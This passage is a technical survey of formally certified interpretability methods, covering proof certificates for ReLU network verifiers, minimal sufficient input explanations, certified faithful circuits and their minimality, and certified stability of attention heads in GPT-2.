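A verifier could support its verdict with a proof that a much simpler program can check. For example, suppose the claim is that f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x) stays above −0.6 for x between −1 and 1. The complete proof splits on whether the second neuron is active and gives a short inequality for each case.

The checker has to confirm that the two cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the definition of ReLU, and that the sums are right. It needs no optimisation, GPU or rule for choosing splits. In larger proofs, the verifier also supplies the multipliers it used to combine the inequalities, and the checker can recompute the combination in exact fractions. Rounding may lead the verifier to choose poor multipliers, which can make a proof fail the check but cannot make a false proof pass. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks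 via Rational Certificates* uses this method.

The main drawback of checkable proofs is their size. β-CROWN needed about 208,000 branches on average for one benchmark of small image classifiers. If each branch came with multipliers for 3,000 neurons, the proof would contain more than 600 million numbers. Every cutting plane and learned clause would need a proof too. Like the verifier, a checker does not test whether the network file and the stated property are correct, or whether the deployed software computes the same function. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs from competitors as a longer-term goal. Until then, agreement between tools built on different methods is useful evidence, but many of them use the same bound-propagation library and could share its bugs.

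Searches for optimal rule lists and trees avoid most numerical problems because they count misclassified records. With 100 records and a penalty of 0.02 per rule, each rule adds the same penalty as two errors, so the program can compare whole numbers without rounding. The result can still be wrong if a bound is faulty or the search skips some candidates. A second program can quickly recount the final tree's errors, but this confirms only the tree's score. To confirm that no better tree exists, it would have to check the justification for discarding each set of trees.

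## Certifying which inputs suffice for a prediction

A robustness proof shows that small changes to an input leave the prediction alone, but it doesn't show which features the prediction depends on. A sufficient explanation addresses this by fixing some features and letting the others vary. For a classifier f, an input x and a radius ε, a set of features S is sufficient if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within ε of x that has the same values as x on S

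Checking whether a given set of features S is sufficient takes one verification query. The query fixes the features in S at their values in x and lets the others vary within the usual box around x. S is sufficient if the verifier proves that the predicted label's score stays highest, and insufficient if it finds a counterexample. The free features can also range over all their possible values instead of staying within a radius of x.

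The set of all features is always sufficient, so the task is to find a small set. The deletion algorithm works as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its value in x.
2. Free one feature and ask the verifier whether the prediction still holds.
3. If it does, leave the feature free. If there is a counterexample, fix the feature again.
4. Move on to the next feature, keeping the earlier ones free, until each has had one turn.

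An image of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 queries, one per pixel. The algorithm needs to test each feature only once, because the region of allowed inputs only grows as it frees more features. If it kept a feature fixed because of a counterexample, freeing that feature at the end would allow the same counterexample. The final set is therefore subset-minimal, meaning that freeing any one of its features breaks the guarantee.

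The subset-minimal set the algorithm finds need not be the smallest sufficient set, because the result depends on the order in which it tries to free features. Take x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at the input (1, 1, 1), where each feature can be 0 or 1. If the algorithm tries x1 first, it can free x1 because x2 and x3 are still fixed at 1. It then has to keep x2 and x3, so it returns {x2, x3}. If it tries x2 and x3 first, it can free both because x1 is still fixed at 1. It then has to keep x1, so it returns {x1}, which is half the size.

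### Redundant conditions in decision trees

Even in a decision tree, the path to a leaf can list more conditions than are needed for the prediction. Suppose a tree for x1 OR x2 tests x1 first. The input (0, 1) follows a path with two conditions, x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, although x2 = 1 is enough.

A different tree would not remove the redundancy, since testing x2 first only moves it to the input (1, 0). If n features are joined by OR, every tree has a path with n conditions, one of which suffices on its own. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that even trees of the smallest possible size can have arbitrarily large redundancy, and that only a very restricted class of functions has trees with none.

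Optimal trees can also test features that a prediction doesn't need. In one tree produced by GOSDT's developers, a path tests five features, but two of them determine the prediction whatever the values of the other three. GOSDT penalises the number of leaves, and a tree with few leaves can still have paths with unnecessary conditions. Izza and colleagues found such paths in trees from textbooks and research papers, and describe redundancy as ubiquitous in trees from several learning algorithms.

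The deletion algorithm easily removes redundant conditions from a path. It ignores one condition, follows both branches wherever the tree tests that feature, and checks whether it can reach a leaf with a different prediction. If it can't, it drops the condition. Shortening one path takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) had already given a quadratic-time test for whether a path is redundant. The shortened path keeps conditions such as "over 60" instead of one person's exact age, so it explains the prediction for everyone who follows that path.

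### The cost of finding the smallest explanation

The changes that would flip the prediction also show which features suffice in the example. At (1, 1, 1), x1 OR (x2 AND x3) becomes 0 if x1 and x2 both change, or if x1 and x3 both change. A sufficient explanation must therefore fix at least one feature from each pair. Fixing x1 is enough, but without x1, both x2 and x3 must be fixed.

The minimal sets of changes are easy to list for a tree, because there is at most one for each path to a different prediction. The hard part is choosing the fewest features to hold fixed so that every set includes a change to at least one of them.

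Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard such questions are for models with yes-or-no features, where the free features can take any value:

| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
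| Can changing at most k features flip the prediction? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |

"coNP-complete" means that one counterexample can refute sufficiency, but sufficiency probably has no short proof in general. Σ₂ᵖ, which is harder still, contains the problems that would be in NP if every NP question had an instant answer. The extra difficulty comes from having to find a set of features and then check it against all values of the other features, though the check is easy for a decision tree.

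Barceló and colleagues propose this kind of complexity as a formal way to compare how interpretable models are. By their measure, trees are more interpretable than networks, but whether trees are more interpretable than linear models depends on the question asked. They do not claim this is the right measure of interpretability.

*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that explanations are harder to find under a weaker guarantee, for example that the prediction stays the same with a probability of at least 95% when the free features are random. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a subset-minimal explanation of this kind for trees in general. The deletion argument fails because fixing an extra feature can lower the probability, so a feature that had to stay at one step might be removable later. The problem is tractable for some restricted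 trees, such as monotone ones.

### Reusing work between queries on a network

For neural networks, each step of the deletion algorithm is itself a hard problem. VeriX (2023) applied the algorithm to image classifiers one feature at a time. Its successor, VeriX+, tries to free a batch of features with one query and halves the batch if the proof fails. It also starts with the features that seem least likely to matter, which tends to give smaller explanations. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) reports that these methods could guarantee subset-minimal explanations only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLU neurons.

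Consecutive queries usually differ by only one free feature, so later methods save time by reusing information from one query in the next.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) first try each query on a smaller network. They build it by merging neurons that behave alike and widening the output into a range that is certain to contain the original network's output. A set of inputs sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original.

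In the toy example, fixing the second and third of three features puts the winning label's score between 31 and 59 in the small network and its rival's between 12 and 28, so the two features suffice. With only the third feature fixed, the ranges are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap, so the small network can't show whether that feature suffices alone. The method then looks for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the prediction changes, the feature that was just freed has to stay fixed. Otherwise the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the example, a slightly larger network gives ranges of 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which proves that the third feature is enough. The next query starts at the network size that last worked.

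This cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for CIFAR-10, and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds for traffic signs. With a 100-second limit on the digits, the explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 when every query used the full network.

Bassan and colleagues also tested Anchors and SIS, two popular methods that look for sufficient features by sampling. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but at most 25% of its explanations were sufficient, and only 3% were on CIFAR-10. SIS did no better, and on the digits it took longer than the certified method.

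FaVeX, an algorithm by De Palma and colleagues, starts the next search from the list of neuron splits that the last one ended with. It also reuses the input that came closest to changing the prediction, varying only the newly freed feature, which often gives a counterexample quickly. Like VeriX+, FaVeX begins with batches of features, but it switches to single features once a single feature fails.

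For traffic signs and a network of 100 ReLU neurons, using batches alone took 477 seconds per image. Reusing the splits cut this to 275 seconds, narrowing the search for counterexamples cut it to 55, and switching to single features cut it to 30. The table gives averages for images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Radius | Pixels in the explanation | Time, one pixel at a time | Time, FaVeX |
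|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 183 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 243 seconds | 48 seconds |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | up to 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 19 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | up to 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 2.2 hours | 1.2 hours |

Reusing splits did not help on the two convolutional networks, probably because a split that works for one query is less likely to work for the next when there are so many neurons.

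Timeouts are a bigger problem at this size. The usual rule is to fix a feature again if the verifier runs out of time, which keeps the explanation sufficient but doesn't guarantee that it is subset-minimal. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the largest network's explanations had 452 pixels and took four hours per image. The verifier found no counterexamples, so all of those pixels were kept because of timeouts, and none had been shown to matter.

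De Palma and colleagues therefore leave undecided pixels free in later queries. This enlarges the search region, which makes counterexamples easier to find, and it produced the result in the last row of the table. Of the 457 pixels, 207 had a counterexample and 249 were undecided. The final explanation fixes both groups, so it is still sufficient. But a counterexample does not prove that the pixel being tested is necessary, because the undecided pixels were also free to change.

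### Freeing many pixels at once

Testing all the features in parallel and freeing every one that passes is unsound, although it would be faster. For example, in x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1, 1, 1), freeing either x1 or x2 alone cannot change the prediction, but freeing both can.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding up limits on each feature's effect. A linear bound from CROWN limits how many points a rival label can gain on the predicted label when a given feature changes. Suppose one rival is 10 points behind and another is 20 behind. Changing each of three pixels can give the first rival at most 2, 7 and 3 points, and the second at most 8, 4 and 3. If all three can change, the first rival could gain up to 12 points, so the prediction isn't guaranteed. If only the first and third can change, the rivals gain at most 5 and 11 points, so the prediction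 cannot change.

Choosing the largest safe set is a knapsack problem, which FAME solves greedily. It repeatedly adds the pixel that, in the worst case, uses up the smallest share of a rival's deficit. In a single round, this came within nine features of the best possible set on average and was 9 to 12 times faster than an exact solver.

The bounds are very loose if every pixel can change at once. FAME therefore computes them assuming that only a limited number of pixels change, frees a batch within that limit, and computes new bounds with the batch free. On a residual network for CIFAR-10, one round freed fewer than 6 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 in 32 minutes. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. Boumazouza and colleagues also report an average of 241 freed pixels for the full method, which is puzzling because its extra steps should only free more.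 With either 241 or 476 pixels freed, more than half of the image stays fixed.

FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to its bounds, so making them subset-minimal requires a final run of VeriX+ with an exact solver. On a small digit classifier, FAME followed by VeriX+ took 34 seconds and left 114 pixels, while VeriX+ alone took 57 seconds and left 160. On one traffic-sign network, the combination was six times faster, but its explanations had 333 features instead of 313. Both methods produce subset-minimal explanations, so the sizes differ only because the methods free features in different orders.

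### Additive models

Some networks have a structure that makes the smallest explanation easy to find. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Suppose the model predicts yes when the total is at least zero, and the total for some person is 7. For each feature, a verifier can work out how far the total could drop if only that feature changed. The features don't interact, so the drops add up.

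If the possible drops are 2, 2, 2 and 6, the first three features can be free together because the total stays at 1 or more, so the explanation needs only one feature. Starting with the largest drop would free only that feature and leave three fixed. Freeing features in order from smallest drop to largest always gives the smallest explanation. Smallest explanations are easy to find for linear classifiers for the same reason.

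In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026), the verifier narrows the range for each feature's drop only until the order of the features is clear. Each of these queries takes little compute because it concerns a network with only one input, and the queries can run in parallel. A binary search through the ordered features then finds the cut-off, so the number of queries on the whole model grows logarithmically with the number of features.

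The table compares this with the deletion algorithm, which frees the features that seem least influential first.

| Data set | Smallest explanation | Time | Deletion algorithm's explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features | 36 seconds | 16.3 features | 637 seconds |
| Credit | 3.8 features | 133 seconds | 3.8 features | 408 seconds |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 features | 318 seconds | 9.5 features | 250 seconds |

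The new method was slower on the loan data, but it proved that no smaller explanation exists. People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's function from sampled points. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, only 31% of the explanations for the credit data and 25% for the loan data were sufficient. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points that changes the prediction.

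### How much the region matters

A sufficient explanation holds only within the chosen region. If the radius is small enough, the network is robust even with every feature free to vary, so the empty set is sufficient. This is true but doesn't identify which features matter. Boumazouza and colleagues exclude images with empty explanations from their averages. De Palma and colleagues explained predictions at a radius of 0.25, using a digit network that its developers had trained to be robust at 0.2.

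A set that suffices at a large radius also suffices at any smaller one, so the smallest explanation can only stay the same or grow as the radius increases. Boumazouza and colleagues state that explanation size is inversely related to the radius, but the reason they give, that larger regions have looser bounds, would also make explanations larger. Explanation sizes are therefore comparable only at the same radius, and computing them at several radii shows more than computing them at one.

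Large regions also include inputs that never occur, which can make explanations longer than necessary. Suppose a tree predicts no for people with no priors, and otherwise predicts yes only for people with more than three. If the two conditions are separate yes-or-no features, an explanation for someone with five priors has to fix both, because the tree would predict no for an impossible person with both no priors and more than three. For trees, Izza and colleagues can add rules that exclude such combinations. Once this one is excluded, "more than three priors" suffices by itself. Finding a subset-minimal explanation still takes polynomial time if the rules have a simple if-then form. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for what makes an image realistic, so for images the main safeguard is a modest radius.

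The most practical objection is that an explanation with 457 of 784 pixels hardly explains anything. De Palma and colleagues reply that the pixels with counterexamples deserve the most attention, and in one of their examples these pixels indicate a recognisable change from one digit to another. But there are on average 207 such pixels for the largest digit network and 467 for the largest CIFAR-10 network. The researchers also did not test whether people find them useful.

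A large explanation doesn't prove that the network relies on many pixels. The verifier may have timed out, the bounds may have been loose, or the algorithm may have freed features in an unlucky order. Only a proof that no smaller set suffices would rule these out, and deciding whether a smaller set suffices is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for general networks.

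## Certifying circuits and attention heads inside a network

Circuit claims resemble sufficient explanations, but they concern the network's components instead of its input features. Hadad and colleagues turn circuit claims into queries for a network verifier.

### One query for a network and its circuit

A verifier normally bounds the output of one network, but faithfulness is about the difference between two: the full network and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore join two copies into a single network with a shared input. The first copy is complete. In the second, they set every component outside the circuit to a constant, such as zero. The circuit is faithful on a region Z if

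|f_circuit(z) − f_full(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

where δ is the tolerance.

The network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.9) has two neurons, and a proposed circuit keeps only the first. At x = 0.5 the circuit and the network both output 0.5, so a test at that point shows no error. For x between 0 and 1, their outputs differ by ReLU(x − 0.9), which reaches a maximum of 0.1 at x = 1, so the circuit is faithful over this interval at a tolerance of 0.1 but not at 0.05.

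For classifiers, the main experiments compare only the score of the correct label, so a circuit can pass this check and still predict a different label.

### Patching with every reachable value

Setting a component to zero may give it a value it never has in normal use. Replacing it with its average over some training data avoids that, but tests only one value. Hadad and colleagues offer a second guarantee that covers a continuous range of values. They hold the test input fixed and let the components outside the circuit take any values the network produces on a region of other inputs.

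The joined network for this query sends the test input x to the circuit and a second input z to a full copy of the network. Extra wiring carries that copy's activations into the circuit wherever a component is missing. The verifier varies z over the region. With a third copy, it can vary the test input and the patched values in the same query.

The two kinds of patching can identify different components as important. Suppose a component adds between 4.9 and 5.1 to the output for every input in the region, and the tolerance is 0.2. Setting the component to zero shifts the output by about 5, so the circuit has to include it. Replacing its value with another reachable one shifts the output by at most 0.2, so the circuit can leave it out. The component contributes to the output, but its contribution barely depends on the input.

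The size of the patching region therefore matters as much as the radius did for sufficient explanations. If the region contains only the test input, the patched values are the original ones, and even an empty circuit reproduces the output exactly. One run on a handwritten digit returned an empty circuit, and the researchers left it out of their results.

### Four grades of minimality

"Minimal circuit" can mean several things, and the exclusive-or network from the start shows how much these meanings differ. The network outputs the exclusive-or (⊕) of six components: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and v₆ = 0. Its output is therefore x₂. A circuit is faithful here if the exclusive-or of its own components is x₂ for all four possible inputs.

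| Grade | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The full network is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it, even though v₆ is useless. In the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃, removing v₂ alone gives x₂ ⊕ x₁, which is wrong, but removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which gives the correct answer. In the circuit of v₂ and v₄, removing either or both breaks it, but the circuit is twice as large as necessary because v₁ alone is enough.

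Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By their definition it is also locally minimal, since removing any one of the five changes the output. So even in a network this small, a locally minimal circuit can be five times as large as the smallest circuit.

Stronger grades take more queries. A binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit by putting the components in a fixed order and testing how many it can remove from the front. If the circuit is still faithful after the first half is removed, the search tries removing more. If not, it tries removing fewer. It stops when removing one more component would make the circuit unfaithful. For a network with 72 components, this takes at most seven queries.

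Greedy removal tries each component once and leaves it out if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit is still faithful, which takes 72 queries. Repeating the pass until no component can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit, but can take up to 2,628 queries. On the exclusive-or network, greedy removal starting from v₆ removes v₆ and then cannot remove any of the other five.

### When greedy removal is enough

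The search gets stuck because adding a component can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. The circuit v₁ computes x₂, but adding v₂ makes it compute x₁ ⊕ x₂. A faithfulness test is monotone if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is also faithful.

With a monotone test, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. The search keeps a component c only if removing it from the current circuit would leave an unfaithful one. By monotonicity, every subset of what remains is then unfaithful too, including every subset of the final circuit that lacks c. The deletion algorithm for input features relies on the same argument. Its test is always monotone, because fixing an extra feature only shrinks the region to be checked. Monotonicity is not automatic for circuits, because adding a component changes the function that the circuit computes.

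Hadad and colleagues prove that their test is monotone when three conditions hold. The circuit must be faithful while the test input and the patched values both vary. The patching region must contain the input region. And the reachable activations must be closed under concatenation, which means that if one input gives some components certain values and another input gives other components certain values, a single input in the patching region must produce all of those values at once.

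Closure is needed because, when a component c joins the circuit, it starts getting its value from the test input, while the components still outside get theirs from some other input. The earlier proof covers this mix of values only if a single input could have produced it.

Real networks can hardly meet this condition, because the values in the first layer determine every value in the second. If any second-layer value must be able to occur with any first-layer values, each second-layer neuron must be constant over the region. The digit network in the minimality experiments has two hidden layers, so the theorem covers it only in that case. The experiments do meet the containment condition, with a radius of 0.012 for patching and 0.01 for inputs. The faithfulness test may still be monotonic in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

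Monotonicity would hold by construction if the verifier let each patched component range independently over its own interval, computed by interval propagation over the patching region. A component added to the circuit would then always have a value that the earlier proof covered. But the proofs would also have to cover combinations of values that the network never produces, which would probably make the circuits larger.

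### A lower bound on circuit size

Monotonicity would also make it possible to prove that no smaller circuit exists. A blocking set is a set of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. If the test is monotone, every faithful circuit must include at least one component from each blocking set. A circuit with none would lie inside what remains of the network after the set is removed, and that remainder fails the test.

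Suppose the verifier finds the blocking sets {a}, {b, c} and {b, d}. The smallest set with a member in each is {a, b}, so every faithful circuit has at least two components. If {a, b} passes the faithfulness check, no smaller faithful circuit exists. If it fails, the bound of two still holds, and the search continues for more blocking sets, which can raise the bound but not lower it. Once the search has found all the blocking sets, the bound equals the size of the smallest faithful circuit.

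Finding the smallest set that shares at least one element with each of the others is called the minimum hitting set problem. It is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often solve it quickly.

This is the closest that circuit discovery comes to the bounds in optimal rule search. A circuit from greedy removal is the incumbent, the hitting set gives the lower bound, and the difference between their sizes is the optimality gap. CORELS gets its bounds by counting errors in a table, but here each blocking set requires a verification query. The digit network's 34 neurons form 6,579 sets of one, two or three. Hadad and colleagues limited each query to 30 seconds and ran 14 queries at a time.

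In tests on 50 digit images, no greedy circuit was smaller than the bound, and some matched it. Some hitting sets also passed the faithfulness check, which would make them the smallest possible circuits if the check is monotone.

When the assumption fails, as in the exclusive-or network, the algorithm can report the wrong minimum. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ from the full network breaks it, so each is a blocking set and the hitting set must contain all five. Those five pass the faithfulness check, so the algorithm would report five as the proven minimum, although v₁ alone is enough. Greedy removal also returns five, so agreement between the two methods is not evidence that the assumption holds.

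### How hard the problem is

Checking even one proposed circuit is as hard as verifying a network. Given any network f with a single output, we can add a final neuron that computes ReLU(f) and propose a circuit that leaves this neuron out by setting it to zero. At zero tolerance, the circuit is faithful exactly when f is never positive in the region, and checking that is an ordinary verification problem.

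Finding the smallest faithful circuit adds a search over subsets of components, and 72 components have about 5 × 10²¹ subsets. The problem has the form "is there a set such that, for every input…". Finding the smallest sufficient explanation has the same form and is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks.

Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed the computational complexity of circuit discovery in a 2025 paper, which Hadad and colleagues cite as evidence that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute. Adolfi and colleagues also introduced quasi-minimal circuits and the binary search that finds them. The search needs few queries, but for a certified circuit each query requires a verification run that may not finish.

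### Certified circuits in four small networks

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to find circuits in four image networks of the kind verification researchers use as benchmarks. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and its components are individual neurons. In the other three, the components are convolutional filters, and the fully connected layers always stay in the circuit. One of these three, TaxiNet, estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway.

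Each circuit had to work for three images of the same class (for TaxiNet, three runway images). The sampling method ran greedy removal and checked faithfulness only on those three images. The certified method required a proof of faithfulness for every input within the radius of each image. Both methods set the removed components to zero. "Held" is the share of circuits from sampling that the verifier then proved faithful over the region.

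| Network | Components | Radius | Size, sampling | Held | Time, sampling | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 19.2 | 2,971 seconds |
| Digits | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 15.8 | 612 seconds |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 29.6 | 991 seconds |
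| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 6.8 | 180 seconds |

All the certified circuits held, by construction, and were only slightly larger than the sampled ones. On the digits, a certified circuit included on average about four neurons that were missing from the sampled circuit and left out about one that was in it. So sampling finds most of the right components but misses a few that matter for nearby inputs.

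The comparison makes certification look somewhat better than it should, because three unaltered images are a weak test. A method that also checked altered copies of the images, or ran an attack after each removal, might have come much closer to the certified results in far less than 50 minutes, though it couldn't have proved that its circuits were faithful.

The result also depends on the radius and on how faithfulness is defined. On the digits, 46% of the sampled circuits held at a radius of 0.005 and none held at 0.05. When the circuit only had to preserve half of the winning label's lead over the runner-up, 73% held, and the sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified ones. When every label's score had to stay within a tolerance of 4, 6% held.

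At the largest radius, some neurons stayed in the certified digit circuits only because the verifier failed to finish. The test measures only the correct label's score, which the other nine output neurons cannot affect, so no circuit should need more than 25 of the 34 neurons. The certified circuits averaged 28.8. The search took about 50 seconds per neuron, which is consistent with queries reaching the 45-second limit for branch and bound. The verifier probably ran out of time because it bounds the two copies of the network with separate relaxations, so it can fail to prove that they agree even where they are identical.

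Patching with reachable values gave a similar picture. Here "held" means that the circuit stayed faithful for every patched value from the region.

| Network | Radius | Size, zero patching | Held | Size, mean patching | Held | Size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 seconds |
| Digits | 0.01 | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 seconds |
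| Traffic signs | 0.005 | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 seconds |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 seconds |

The percentages leave out circuits whose final check timed out. This makes little difference for most rows, but on CIFAR-10 it removed 31% of the cases. If we count them, the share of zero-patched circuits that held could be from 32% to 63%.

On the digits, the certified circuits were smaller than the others because reachable values disturb the network less than zeros do. They averaged 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 and 23.2 at 0.05. The CIFAR-10 circuits kept 66 of 72 filters at a strict tolerance of 0.1, so proving that those filters suffice does little to explain the network.

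Hadad and colleagues looked informally at what the extra components do. For one picture of a bird, the certified circuit kept a first-layer filter that the sampled circuit had dropped. Of the filters kept in that layer, only this one responded positively to the area below the bird, where most of the alteration was. This suggests that the filter helps stabilise the circuit, but it is a single example.

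### Circuits that stay the same when the data changes

Circuit discovery starts from a set of examples of a concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, and swapping a few photographs can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) aims to guarantee that the discovered circuit does not depend on such choices of examples.

Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

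1. Delete each example from the data set at random with probability p.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on what is left.
3. Repeat many times, and record how often each component ends up in the circuit.
4. Include a component if its share of the runs is above a threshold τ, exclude it if the share is below 1 − τ, and otherwise abstain.

The guarantee covers every data set that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where r is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. An edit can affect a run only if the edited example is not randomly deleted. All r edited examples are deleted with probability pʳ, so the edits can change a component's share by at most 1 − pʳ. A share that starts above τ therefore stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

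With τ at 0.95 and p at 0.9, the guarantee covers five edits. With p at 0.8 it covers two, and with p at 0.5 it covers none. To tolerate more edits, the discovery algorithm has to run on a smaller fraction of the data.

The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that the decision on each certified component stays the same, but this argument proves only that the decision never switches between "in" and "out". It can still change to "abstain". Suppose an algorithm always includes a component unless one particular photograph is present. On data without that photograph, the component's share is 100%. After someone adds the photograph, the share falls to p, because the algorithm includes the component only when the photograph is deleted. If p is 0.8, the share is still a majority but is below the threshold of 0.95, so the method would now abstain.

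Hadad and colleagues take a given circuit and prove that its output stays close to the network's on a region of inputs. Anani and colleagues instead prove a property of the discovery procedure, and do not prove that the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour anywhere. Under their method, an algorithm that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every data set would receive the strongest possible guarantee. Their guarantee also has a chosen probability of error, because they estimate each component's share from a limited number of random runs.

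Faithfulness therefore has to be tested by experiment, and the results are encouraging. The method doesn't need to bound the network's activations, so it runs on much larger models, including ResNet-101, a vision transformer and GPT-2. On images from unfamiliar distributions, its circuits were up to 56% more accurate than those of the underlying algorithms and had up to 41% fewer neurons. On language tasks, they needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy. In one example, a circuit for "African crocodile", the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and abstained on neurons that respond to birds, which presumably appeared in the backgrounds of some photographs.

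### Three questions about an attention head

A circuit certificate concerns the output. For attention heads, Zhang and colleagues pose three queries about what can change within a small region around an input:

- *Top tokens.* Do the k tokens with the largest attention weights stay the same?
- *Evidence mass.* Does the total weight on a chosen group of tokens stay above a threshold?
- *Entropy.* Within what range does the spread of the attention stay? Entropy is zero if one token gets all the weight and highest if all tokens get the same.

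All three become easier to prove because attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a verifier has shown that the weight on token A is between 0.45 and 0.6, on B between 0.2 and 0.46, and on C between 0.15 and 0.3. Taken separately, these ranges allow B to have more weight than A. But since A has at least 0.45 and C at least 0.15, B can have at most 0.40, so A always has the largest weight. The lower limits for A and B add up to 0.65, but A and B together must have at least 0.7 because C can have at most 0.3.

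For the single top token, the method can skip the weights altogether. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it is enough to show that every rival's score stays below the leader's. In the first layer, if nothing nonlinear precedes the attention, the difference between two scores is a quadratic function of the changes to the input. Suppose it is

−2 + 0.5a + 0.8b + 0.4ab − a²

where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The terms with a, b and ab add at most 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, and −a² adds at most zero. The difference is therefore at most −0.3, and the leader keeps its place. GPT-2 normalises its inputs before the attention, so the bound needs an extra error term there.

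### Two heads with one label

In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two names appears twice. They labelled heads 0.1 and 0.10 (heads 1 and 10 of layer 0, the first layer) duplicate-token heads. Such a head attends from the second mention of a name to the first.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 60 sentences. The first column of percentages shows how often the head attended to the expected token on the unchanged input. The other columns show how often they certified that the head's top token stays the same.

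| Head | Expected target, unchanged input | Certified, radius 0.0005 | Certified, radius 0.001 | Certified, radius 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 47% | 7% | 0% |

Head 0.1 attended to the expected token in only 36 of the 60 unaltered sentences, so running both it and head 0.10 on all the sentences would have shown a difference without a proof. The paper therefore overstates when it describes the gap of 98 percentage points between the two heads as invisible to inspection of single inputs.

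Head 0.5 is better evidence that certification adds information beyond accuracy on unaltered sentences. It got 59 of 60 unaltered sentences right, almost matching head 0.10, but at a radius of 0.001 its certified rate was 3%, compared with 95% for head 0.10.

A low certified rate can come from loose bounds instead of unstable attention, but loose bounds seem to be a minor problem in the first layer of GPT-2. On another set of inputs at a radius of 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of the queries about the top token, and an attack failed to change the top token in 72.7%. The true share of queries with a stable top token must lie between these two figures.

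Proving that several heads are stable together is harder. Heads 0.1 and 0.10 passed together on only one of the 60 sentences at the smallest radius. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 passed together on all 60, and still passed on 54 at a radius of 0.002. But stability doesn't show that a head does the job in question, since a head that always attends to the same position would be perfectly stable.

Zhang and colleagues found a case of this in a toy model with two heads per layer and 1,218 parameters. Removing either of two heads left accuracy at 100%. One had very stable attention, and the other's attention shifted with the input. Keeping the head that shifted made the model more resistant to attacks, because the task required finding a marked token whose position varied. Across 20 trained copies, choosing heads this way gave 84.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 78.5% for the common rule of thumb of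 keeping the head with the larger gradient. A high certified rate was a good sign for a head in GPT-2 but a bad sign for one in the toy model, so interpreting the rate requires knowing what the head is supposed to do.

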